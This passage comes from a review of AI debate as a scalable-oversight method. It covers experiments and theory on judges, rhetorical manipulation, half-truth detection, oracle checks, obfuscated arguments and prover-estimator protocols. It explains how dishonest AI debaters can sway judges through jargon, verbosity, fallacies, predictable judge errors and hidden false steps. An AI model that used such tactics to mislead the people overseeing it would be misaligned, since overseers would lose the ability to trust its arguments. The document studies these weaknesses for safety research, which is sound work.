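Other parts of the prompt conflict with this rule. The judge has to consider whether a cited source is generally thought reliable, which it can't tell from the transcript alone. It also has to put each argument in its strongest form, which may mean supplying a premise the debater left out. The instructions on unanswered arguments are inconsistent too. Prasad and Nguyen told the debaters that any argument they failed to answer would count as conceded, but told the judges to assess it on its merits first and only then consider what the lack of a reply meant.

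All six judges agreed on only 23 of the 60 debates, and they split three to three on seven. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time, although Prasad and Nguyen had tried to make the motions balanced. They therefore did not rely on the verdicts for their main findings. The disagreement shows that judges given the same detailed rules can still reach different decisions. No panel judged without the rule against outside knowledge, so the results don't show whether that rule caused the disagreement.

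### Premises nobody states

Judges have difficulty considering only stated premises because almost every argument leaves some unstated. For example, "The captain signed the inspection report, so he knew about the crack" assumes that the report mentioned the crack and that the captain read what he signed. A judge that rejects every argument with a gap like this will accept few arguments, but if it fills the gap itself, it adds a premise that no debater has defended and that may be the wrong one.

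*Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (Ku, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can identify a missing premise. Each of its 444 questions gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible premises, only one of which correctly connects the reason to the claim. In one question, the claim is that young people's votes matter and the reason is that all votes matter. The possible premises are that many young people vote and that many don't. Ku and colleagues point out that both look plausible. The first suggests that young voters deserve recognition, and the second suggests that their votes are especially valuable because so few of them vote.

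GPT-4o-mini, working alone, chose correctly 79.3% of the time when given both options. A judge reading a debate presumably has a harder task, because it has to think of the possible premises as well as choose between them.

The researchers then had two copies of the model discuss each question until they agreed, for up to ten rounds. In some discussions each copy began by choosing a premise, and in others the researchers assigned them opposite ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

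| Starting premises | Taking turns | Writing simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the debaters | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| Assigned to the debaters | 69.8 | 72.1 |

Discussion improved accuracy when the debaters chose their own premises and reduced it when the premises were assigned. With turn-taking, debaters who had chosen their premises corrected 49 of the single model's mistakes and got 15 of its correct answers wrong, while debaters with assigned premises corrected 35 and got 77 wrong. Ku and colleagues blame "rhetorical rigidity". A debater with the weaker premise would defend it emphatically, and in one published discussion that debater persuaded the other to accept the wrong answer.

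This result may not count against the usual practice of assigning each debater an answer, because these discussions had no judge. The debaters had to reach agreement themselves, and the researchers counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer. Debaters with assigned premises always started out disagreeing, while those who chose their own could agree at once and stop. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from deadlock, though the figures don't show how much. A judge can decide a debate even if neither side gives way, and Khan and colleagues found that debates with assigned answers helped judges who couldn't see the story.

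### A false premise that nobody contests

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the sun sets later in Reno, Nevada, or in Los Angeles on the spring equinox. The debater for Los Angeles argues that the sun sets later the farther west you go within a time zone, that Los Angeles is farther west than Reno, and that the sun therefore sets later in Los Angeles. The argument is valid, but its second premise is false. Reno is farther west because the California coast slants so far to the southeast, and the sun sets about six minutes later in Reno. The debater for Reno doesn't notice the mistake and talks about Reno's altitude instead.

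A judge who applies the rule strictly has to accept the false premise and pick Los Angeles. A judge who remembers the map and may use its own knowledge can reject the premise and pick Reno. But a judge who remembers only that California is west of Nevada would find the false premise convincing. If the debater for Reno had written that Reno is farther west, and nobody had contested it, the same judge might have rejected this true premise, a mistake the strict rule would have prevented.

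Which judge does better depends on how often uncontested premises are false. Call that share *f*. A strict judge accepts every uncontested premise, so it is wrong about a share *f* of them. Suppose that a judge using its own knowledge rejects a share *d* of the false ones and, by mistake, a share *e* of the true ones. It is wrong about

*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)*e*

of them, which is lower than *f* only if *fd* > (1 − *f*)*e*.

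Suppose 10% of uncontested premises are false, and a judge using its own knowledge rejects 60% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. That judge is wrong about 8.5% of uncontested premises, while a strict judge, which accepts them all, is wrong about 10%. If a stronger opponent contests more of the false premises, so that only 2% of the uncontested ones are false, the error rate is 5.7% for the judge using its own knowledge and 2% for the strict judge. Strict rules therefore suit debates with capable opponents.

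A judge's own knowledge is also least useful where opponents are most likely to miss a false premise. If the judge is a copy of the debaters, as in CHAL, it will tend to share the false beliefs that kept the opponent from objecting. And if the debate is about an unfamiliar story, general knowledge will reveal few of the false premises.

The rule itself requires a strict judge to accept an uncontested falsehood. Only data can show whether judges do better with or without the rule, and none of these three studies compared the two on the same debates. Such a comparison would also have to check that the judges follow the rule, since the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study did not always do so. A designer could also reverse the default, so that any uncited or unproved result counts as wrong.

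Two of CHAL's published exchanges suggest that a judge of this kind can reward a doubtful citation more than an admission of uncertainty. In both, the supernaturalist asks how the empiricist knows that the unpredictable part of people's choices is only measurement error, not real indeterminism. In one debate, the empiricist replies that "Doe et al. (2024)" ruled this out with independent estimates of the noise. The study may well not exist, since Doe is the customary name for an unidentified person, but the supernaturalist had not questioned its existence. The judge called the methods standard and gave the reply 0.8 for logic. In the other debate, the empiricist admits that the question is unresolved and needs more research. The judge counted this as a concession and gave it 0.1.

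## True facts and misleading rhetoric in detective debates

Even if a rule could keep every false premise out of a debate, a debater could still mislead the judge through emphasis, bad reasoning or omission. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much rhetoric alone can sway a judge when both debaters have to stick to the facts.

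### Two suspects and six speeches

The debates are about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. One model accuses Fiona Duncan, the real thief, whose pointed heels leave deep marks in carpets. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, who is innocent but wears a baggy suit with large pockets. The wrong suspect in each story is the innocent character who got the most votes for culprit from readers on the puzzle website that published it.

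The judges are people who read only the debate, so they are context-blind. Each debate has six turns:

- In turns 1 and 2, each side retells the story, choosing facts that favour its case but accusing nobody.
- In turns 3 and 4, each side accuses its suspect and explains how the evidence supports the accusation.
- In turns 5 and 6, each side rejects the other's accusation and repeats its own, without new evidence.

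The debaters may interpret the facts in different ways, but their instructions forbid them to invent any. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches in turns 3 to 6 to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment:

- Anchoring is the tendency to judge later information against whatever came first. The debater keeps returning to one fact from its opening and asks whether the other side's evidence outweighs it.
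- Verbosity works because people can mistake length for thoroughness. The debater makes a longer case, with an extra reason and more facts.
- Some fallacies are easy to overlook. The debater relies on one of seven, such as a false dilemma, which presents two explanations as if no others existed.
- Jargon can make a speaker seem expert. The debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms, so that a witness's muddle about times becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".

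Each of the four manipulations was applied to the side accusing the real culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. With two versions of each, every story had 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 manipulated debates and one ordinary debate, for a total of 68 debates across the four stories.

### Separating influence from correctness

The analysis covers 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for picking the right side. Of these, 297 read a manipulated debate and 72 an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for choices between two options:

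ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *βX*

Here *p* is the probability that a participant picks side A, which always speaks first. *X* is 1 if side A uses the manipulation, −1 if side B uses it, and 0 if neither does. The number *α* measures any general preference for side A, and *β* measures the manipulation's effect on votes. The formula does not include which side is right. Since the true and the false side used the manipulations about equally often, a positive *β* means that the manipulation attracts votes whichever side uses it.

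The estimates were *α* = 0.448 and *β* = 0.366. When side A uses the manipulation, the right-hand side is 0.814, or a 69% chance of picking A. When side B uses it, the right-hand side is 0.082, or a 52% chance of picking A. Half the difference between these probabilities is the average shift towards the side using the manipulation, 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (*p* = .002).

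The manipulations did not change average accuracy, because they helped participants identify the culprit as often as they misled them. According to the published counts, participants were right in 51.4% of ordinary debates and 51.5% of manipulated ones. The same counts imply that participants were right about 60% of the time when only the culprit's accuser used the manipulation, and about 43% of the time, which is worse than chance, when only the innocent suspect's accuser did.

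The 51.4% for ordinary debates is itself a bad result, far below the 84% and 88% that people reached when judging the hidden-story debates of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The detective debates had no checked quotations, the debaters followed a plan that fixed the purpose of almost every sentence, and the researchers had picked the most tempting wrong suspect. The website's readers, who had the full text, suspected the real culprit more than any other suspect in all four stories. Those readers were puzzle fans who chose to vote, so the comparison is rough, but the debates probably lost much of what the stories contained.

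### Reasons for caution

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect by itself, even before correcting for the number of tests:

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |
| Overlooked fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |

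Only 72 to 76 people saw each manipulation, too few to detect effects of this size reliably. The four estimates are similar, so the experiment is evidence of an overall effect but doesn't establish which techniques produce it.

Of the four, verbosity came closest to statistical significance, but it is also the least purely rhetorical, because the longer speeches included an extra reason and more facts from the story. A judge who hasn't read the story has good grounds to find two pieces of evidence more convincing than one, so some of this shift may be sensible.

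Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. Six language models judged each manipulated debate and the matching ordinary one. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and otherwise regenerated it. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and speeches written in the same styles without this selection would probably have less effect. But training debaters on a judge's verdicts would also select whatever wins, and would do so for far longer. The researchers told the models to use these techniques, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would learn them on their own.

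A more serious limit is that the opponent never reacted to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Nobody pointed out a false dilemma or translated the jargon into plain words, although exposing such tactics is the opponent's main job in debate. The detective debates therefore did not test a remedy that Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, which is for judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes, even if the result no longer answers the original question. They also saw that this remedy could fail. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the emotional one.

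The results for ordinary debates are puzzling too. Participants picked side A in 70.8% of ordinary debates, 66.9% of debates in which side A used a manipulation, and 49.7% of debates in which side B did. Compared with ordinary debates, manipulation did not help side A but gained side B 21 points. This may be due to chance, because with 72 participants the 70.8% figure could easily be off by 10 points. The regression estimate for ordinary debates is 61.0%, assuming that manipulation helps both sides equally.

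Having only four stories also makes a finding about speaking order hard to interpret. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second, which Liu and colleagues call a first-speaker advantage. But each story was always debated in the same order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and second in those about a stolen briefcase and a stolen trophy. The first two stories may have been easier to judge. Among the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback and 66% for the necklace, but 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. Running each debate in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story.

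### Noticing the manipulation

After the verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating. 55% of those who read a manipulated debate said yes, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary debate with no manipulation. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly named the biased side, and 11% also named the right technique. Verbosity was the easiest technique to identify, but only 21% named it.

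Participants who correctly identified the biased side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But participants were asked about bias after they voted, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Spotting the manipulated side did not make participants more accurate. Those who spotted it were right 52% of the time, and the rest were right 51% of the time. This is to be expected if the manipulated side is right half the time, because a judge who marks down a speech for its jargon will do so whether its accusation is true or false. Prior familiarity with the technique did not change how often participants sided with the debater using it. Participants who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, whereas the confident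 judges in Khan and colleagues' study were usually right.

Relying on physical evidence looked more promising. Participants who based their decision on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Nearly all of this difference comes from the necklace story, where the heel marks were the decisive clue. In that story, participants who cited physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others, many of whom were distracted by the colonel's pockets. In the quarterback story, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Directing people to physical evidence would therefore help only when it points to the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that cover evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, as some courts and debating competitions do, but they have not tested this.

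### True claims that leave something out

Each opening speech in the detective debates was selective by design. The judge heard the facts that one side left out only because the other side had a reason to mention them. Omissions are harder to deal with when a claim comes without a rebuttal, as most political claims do. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as a claim that is factually correct but misleads by omitting something important. The paper introduces PolitiFact-Hidden, a benchmark of about 15,000 political claims, to test whether systems can detect half-truths.

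*Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a politician who cut the national debt by 15%. The cut is real, but the debt had risen by 20% earlier in the same term. A debt of 100 would have grown to 120 and then fallen to 102, ending the term higher than it began.

Their system, RADAR, uses a debate to look for such gaps:

1. A search program finds the 20 passages in a collection of documents that seem most relevant to the claim.
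2. A model playing a politician builds the most persuasive case for the claim that the passages support.
3. A model playing a scientist looks for missing context, weak support and selective framing.
4. The two give opening, rebuttal and closing speeches.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the debate and labels the claim true, half-true or false.

The judge sees the same passages as the debaters, so this is not a context-blind design. But the search can miss a crucial document, and then none of the three models has it.

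After each round, the system computes the judge's probability of stopping minus its probability of continuing, and the probability the judge assigns to its most likely label. The debate ends early only if both numbers reach thresholds that the researchers set on separate examples. With the Llama 3 8B model, 1,111 of 2,000 debates ended before the third round, and accuracy did not fall.

### What the half-truth debates caught

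Using GPT-4o-mini, RADAR labelled 77.7% of claims correctly. One model working alone with the same passages scored 58.4%, and D2D, an earlier debate system with fixed sides for and against, scored 63.0%. But about 75% of the test claims were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored about 75% without detecting any half-truths.

The results for the 406 half-true claims are more informative. This table shows how three systems labelled them when all used the Qwen2.5-7B model. The FIRE system alternates between searching for evidence and checking the claim, without a debate.

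| System | Labelled true | Labelled half-true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 45 | 260 | 101 |
| D2D | 71 | 175 | 160 |
| FIRE | 155 | 126 | 125 |

RADAR identified 64% of the half-truths and accepted far fewer of them as true. But only 48% of the claims it labelled half-true were half-truths, and most of the rest were false.

The suspicion also led RADAR to misjudge true claims. It labelled 31 of the 93 true claims half-true, while FIRE did this to only nine. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scientist can raise minor objections that cause a true claim to be labelled half-true. Almost any claim leaves something out, so an opponent told to find omissions will usually find one. The judge has to decide whether the missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes.

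A claim about the boxer Wladimir Klitschko shows how that decision can change the verdict. The claim is that he auctioned his Olympic medal to raise money for Ukrainian children. He did so in 2012, but someone reading the claim after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 might think the auction was a response to the war. Tang and colleagues ran one debate between an advocate and a critic and another between a politician and a scientist. In both, one debater objected that the auction had nothing to do with the war. The first judge still called the claim true, while the second called it half-true.

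Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the debaters' roles, and the politician and scientist did score better than the advocate and critic over the whole test. But the judges' instructions also differed. Only the judge of the politician and scientist had to consider common sense, "universal human values" and the effects on families and communities. Since both judges heard the objection about the war, their instructions may explain some of the gap. Running both pairs of debaters before the same judge would show whether they do.

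RADAR's accuracy also depends on how much evidence its search supplies. On a sample of 150 claims, divided equally among the three labels, accuracy was 47% with one passage and 70% with 20. A debater can hardly point out an omitted fact that none of the passages contains. On another benchmark, AVeriTeC, RADAR was right about 74% of claims overall but did poorly on the category for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, the closest match to half-truths. Tang and colleagues read 50 of the system's mistakes on political claims and found that 28 came from ignoring an explicit limit in the claim, such as a date, a percentage or a particular group of people.

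In a debate about a story hidden from the judge, the opponent can read the whole text, so a failed search is less of a danger. But unlike RADAR's judge, this judge can't check the text to see whether an objection about an omission is fair.

### Errors a debater can predict

A judge's weakness for jargon is a systematic error, one that a debater can predict and exploit. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game firmly believes that 91 is prime. Bob correctly traces Alice's false count to 91, but the judge rules for Alice even though Bob played perfectly. If the judge instead misjudged one number in a hundred at random, Alice could not know which number to pass off as prime, and she would win only about 1% of the time.

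Having many places to hide a lie makes this easier. If a judge is wrong about a share *ε* of final questions, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of *k* of them, the chance that at least one gives the wrong verdict is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*

if the errors fall independently. With *ε* = 1% and *k* = 200, the chance is 87%. A judge who is right 99% of the time on average can therefore lose to a debater who knows where the other 1% lies, and training on the judge's verdicts is a way to find out.

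Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 proposal, addresses this weakness in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes the judge is wrong on at most a share *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Irving also lets Bob change some of the judge's answers.

Letting Bob change a small set of answers protects against Alice. If her statement holds whichever answers he changes, it also holds when he corrects exactly the ones the judge got wrong, so it is true by the standards of a judge who makes no mistakes. However, Alice can no longer establish truths that depend on only a few answers. With 100 numbers and *ε* = 1%, the judge may be wrong about one number and Bob may change one more. Alice could then show that there are between 23 and 27 primes below 100, but not that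 there are exactly 25.

This protection covers a small number of errors in unknown places. Irving hopes to deal with known errors by other means, and a documented weakness among judges for jargon or long speeches would presumably count as known. The assumption also has to be true of the human judges, and only experiments can show whether it is.

A jury is another possible defence. Liu and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries. Simple arithmetic shows both. If five jurors are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time.

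When a manipulation leaves most people wrong, voting makes the result worse. In the detective debates, judges were right about 43% of the time when the debater accusing the innocent suspect used a manipulation. If five such judges voted independently on equally hard debates, their majority would be right only 37% of the time. A jury needs enough members with different blind spots to change the majority. If four of five jurors wrongly believe that 91 is prime, the fifth will be outvoted unless the jurors can talk before they vote.

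## Premises the judge cannot check

A judge who cannot read the source material might still be able to check a few of the debaters' claims against it. A 2026 experiment let judges do this by questioning another model that had the text. Judges who could ask a few questions made more mistakes than those who could ask none.

### A few questions to an oracle

The debates were about three invented continents, which Claude Opus 4.6 described in about a page each, so the facts could not have been in any model's training data. Each of the 106 questions required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of the Ossene Compact relative to its rival's. The correct answer was that the blockade strengthened it, because the Compact learned to smelt iron and the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was that the blockade weakened it,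 because the Compact lost its supply of tin and had to develop an inferior substitute.

Each debate had four steps:

1. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both with the description, argue for opposite answers over three rounds.
2. The judge reads the debate without the description. It is either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.
3. The judge may ask an "oracle", a further copy of the 70B model that has the description, whether the text supports a particular assertion. The oracle replies "yes", "no" (the text contradicts it) or "not addressed".
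4. The judge picks an answer.

Each judge decided the same 318 debates, three per question, with an allowance of zero, one, two and five questions. The larger judge also decided 39 debates with an allowance of 20. The table gives judge accuracy in per cent:

| Judge | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.4 | 78.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 | Not tested |

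The larger judge made 6 mistakes when it could ask no questions and 30 when it could ask two. The smaller judge's mistakes rose from 59 to 83. The perfect score with 20 questions means little, because a judge that could ask none would probably make at most one mistake in 39 debates.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle but wrongly with it. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had answered "no". For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reports the payment but does not mention any dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no". In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest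 debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case.

The oracle's replies can only add to what a judge could learn from the transcript, so the judges must have used them badly. Suppose a judge is 98% sure of answer A after reading a debate, or odds of 49 to 1. The oracle then says "no" to a claim by A's defender. If a "no" is ten times as likely when A is wrong as when A is right, the odds fall to 4.9 to 1, and the judge should still be 83% sure of A. The judge should switch only if a "no" is more than 49 times as likely when A is wrong than when A is right. A judge who treats each reply as decisive will overturn many correct verdicts.

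The experimenter thinks the oracle's false "no" replies may be a flaw in the experiment's design more than in debate. But the program that checked quotations in Anthropic's debates made a similar error when it marked the honest side's best evidence as unverified. Any automatic check seems likely to make some errors like these, and they do the most harm when the judge was already right.

The 98.1% is surprising for a judge that knew nothing about these continents. The experiment never tested the judge on only the question and the two answers, so the wording may have revealed some of the correct answers. In the published debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater never denied the main facts, but called the growth in iron output "misleading" and the rival's lost tolls temporary. When both sides agree on the facts, an oracle has little to settle. It might have been more useful against debaters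 who invented facts. The models were weak by the standards of 2026, and all of the debaters and judges came from one model family.

### A hundred plausible steps

An oracle also needs to know the answer. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that nobody in the debate can find. They had been testing debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which every step looked plausible, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. The honest debater could only reply that each step had a small chance of being the false one. Buhl and colleagues assume that a debate protocol can avoid such arguments.

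Suppose an argument has 100 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and each is 99% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If exactly one step is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step is still 99% likely to be true, but the argument certainly fails. If the steps are either all true or all false, the argument has a 99% chance of holding. So if we know only that each step is 99% likely to be true, the chance that the whole argument holds could be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

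Checking some of the steps doesn't help much either. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the argument has no false step or exactly one. After checking *m* steps at random and finding nothing wrong, the judge's probability that the argument is sound should be

100 ÷ (200 − *m*)

That is 53% after ten checks and 67% after 50. To be 95% sure, the judge has to check 95 of the 100 steps.

Debate was supposed to make this unnecessary, because the opponent would lead the judge to the false step, as Bob does in the prime-counting game. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which the opponent can't. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from cryptography, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it has no factors picks a number *X* of suitable size and claims that there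 is no factor below *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to be able to factor the number to know every time which one to attack.

A judge might dismiss this argument, since proving that the fast test works is much easier than finding the factors, so Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it implies the wrong answer, then defends both statements in the same way.

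Formal logic shows how quickly this hides the error. Let *F* be false, and let *A* be a statement with an even chance of being true. To defend *F*, the debater asserts

- *A*
- *A* implies *F*

If *A* is false, the error is in the first line. If *A* is true, the error is in the second, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Either way, exactly one line is false, and each has a 50% chance of being it. The debater can now defend *A* with a new even-chance statement *B*, by asserting

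- *B* implies *A*
- (*B* implies *A*) implies *A*

and can defend "*A* implies *F*" in the same way with another statement, *C*. Exactly one of the resulting four lines is false, and each has a 25% chance of being it. After seven doublings from the original claim there are 128 lines, each more than 99% credible, and the conclusion is as false as ever.

A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. An expert may know an answer through concepts and instincts built up over years, and may need many steps to justify it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments about physics had around 20 or 30 parts before half of the argument was written out, and an error in any of many parts could have ruined them. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim, which they think is probably unreasonable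 to expect. The honest debater may also recognise an opponent's argument as the suspicious kind, but only from an intuition that the judge has no reason to share.

This weakens the theoretical case for debate. The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to fast computations, developers can trust only answers in the class MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check with a fast randomised procedure. The problem arises when the premises are hard for both the opponent and the judge to check. Debates about short stories mostly avoid it because each debater can search the whole text.

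### Putting a probability on every claim

Barnes and Christiano had already let debaters state probabilities, which requires a different way of scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore used a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With logarithmic scoring, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 relative to the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

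Prover-estimator debate, which researchers proposed in 2025, builds a whole protocol around such estimates. The opponent no longer has to find the false step, only to state how likely each one is to be false. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and defends it. The estimator, Bob, begins by giving a probability that the main claim is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
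2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is true. Alice's reward for each round is

*w* × *s* × (*v* − *p*)

and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign. Here *p* is the probability Bob has already given to the current claim. The number *s* is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The value *v* is 1 for true and 0 for false. A program draws it at random from Bob's new probabilities for the subclaims, so on average it equals the probability they imply for the current claim. In the last round, *v* is the judge's decision. The weight *w* grows from round to round, so a late exposure outweighs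 everything earlier. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 90%, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 60%. When *w* is 1, Alice gains 0.3 on average if she said the 90% was too high and loses 0.3 on average if she said it was too low. If Bob's estimates are consistent, she gains nothing from this comparison.

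The four-line argument for *F* shows how the scoring deals with obfuscation. Bob doesn't know which line is false, so he gives each of them 75% and adds that exactly one is false. This is consistent with giving *F* no chance. Alice doesn't know either. If she picks a line and calls 75% too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, which averages zero. She could gain on average only if she knew better than Bob where the error is. The theorem shows that Bob, with a limited amount of extra computation, can always find probabilities that Alice can barely improve on. This computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so each split has to be small.

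### Arguments that one error can overturn

Bob could use the same estimates against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 steps of her argument are true, but Bob assigns the conclusion a probability of zero. He claims that exactly one step is false but that he can't tell which, so he assigns each step a probability of 99%. When Alice picks a step and the judge confirms it, she gains only 0.01 before weighting, even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion.

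The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, for every *ε*, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most *ρε* when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. Lower values are better. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a *ρ* of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

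The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1) over *d* rounds of splitting, on a scale where the final round is worth at most 1. With three rounds, that minimum is 1/256 if *ρ* is 4 and 1/100,000,000 if *ρ* is 100. The guarantee also requires Alice to know the right answer to every subclaim she uses. If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, and training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob replies as well as he can, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly. If honest arguments aren't stable, the protocol still doesn't reward lying, but it may fail to reward true answers.

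Barnes praised the mathematics but did not consider it "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The honest physics arguments that she and Christiano studied were long chains, the kind of argument that lacks stability.

The requirement is easier to see in a later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). Bob again chooses which subclaim to examine, but he may instead object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors. If he can demonstrate this, Alice loses.

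Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misreported. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds, and his chance of picking a misreported one is at least

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

When Alice claims a two-thirds majority, a few attempts will probably expose her. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In that case he objects to the argument's sensitivity. Bob's chance of catching a lie in one attempt is 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare one.

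These chances multiply across levels. If Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, she ends up with 970,299 final claims. With a *ρ* of 4 at each level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one in each debate, and about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching a lie. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does.

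Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses the judge only as a source of yes-or-no answers. Verifying a long argument that needs every step therefore still takes about as much work as checking all the steps. This may not matter in mathematics, because programs can check every line of a formal proof. Elsewhere, their result supports their advice to be suspicious of an argument if its steps rest on fuzzy human judgment and one error can overturn it.

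Both theorems assume the judge's answer to the last subclaim is correct. This is a strong assumption for a context-blind judge, who can't open the paper Bob picks.

### What training produced

The guarantees also don't cover whether ordinary training will reach the equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this in prover-estimator debate on the short-story questions from QuALITY. The main claim was that a particular answer to a question was correct. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters played the prover, and a separate copy played the estimator, which could read the story. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

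The researchers trained the estimator after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is its probability for a subclaim and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if false. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for making arguments that led to correct answers.

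Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the measured distance between its outputs and the original model's stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days. In a debate by the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave everything a probability near 50%. In a comparison without training, some Brier scores appeared perfect because the estimator failed to produce a valid probability.

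Guan and Hou call this an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even when gradient-based training has no practical way to reach that equilibrium. They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't rule out scale as the explanation. The models were too weak to split a claim sensibly, and with up to 100 batches the smallest prover had only about 20 updates, too few to show what a well-trained prover would do. The estimator was also trained to give accurate probabilities, not to beat the prover, so the two models weren't playing the game in the theorem.

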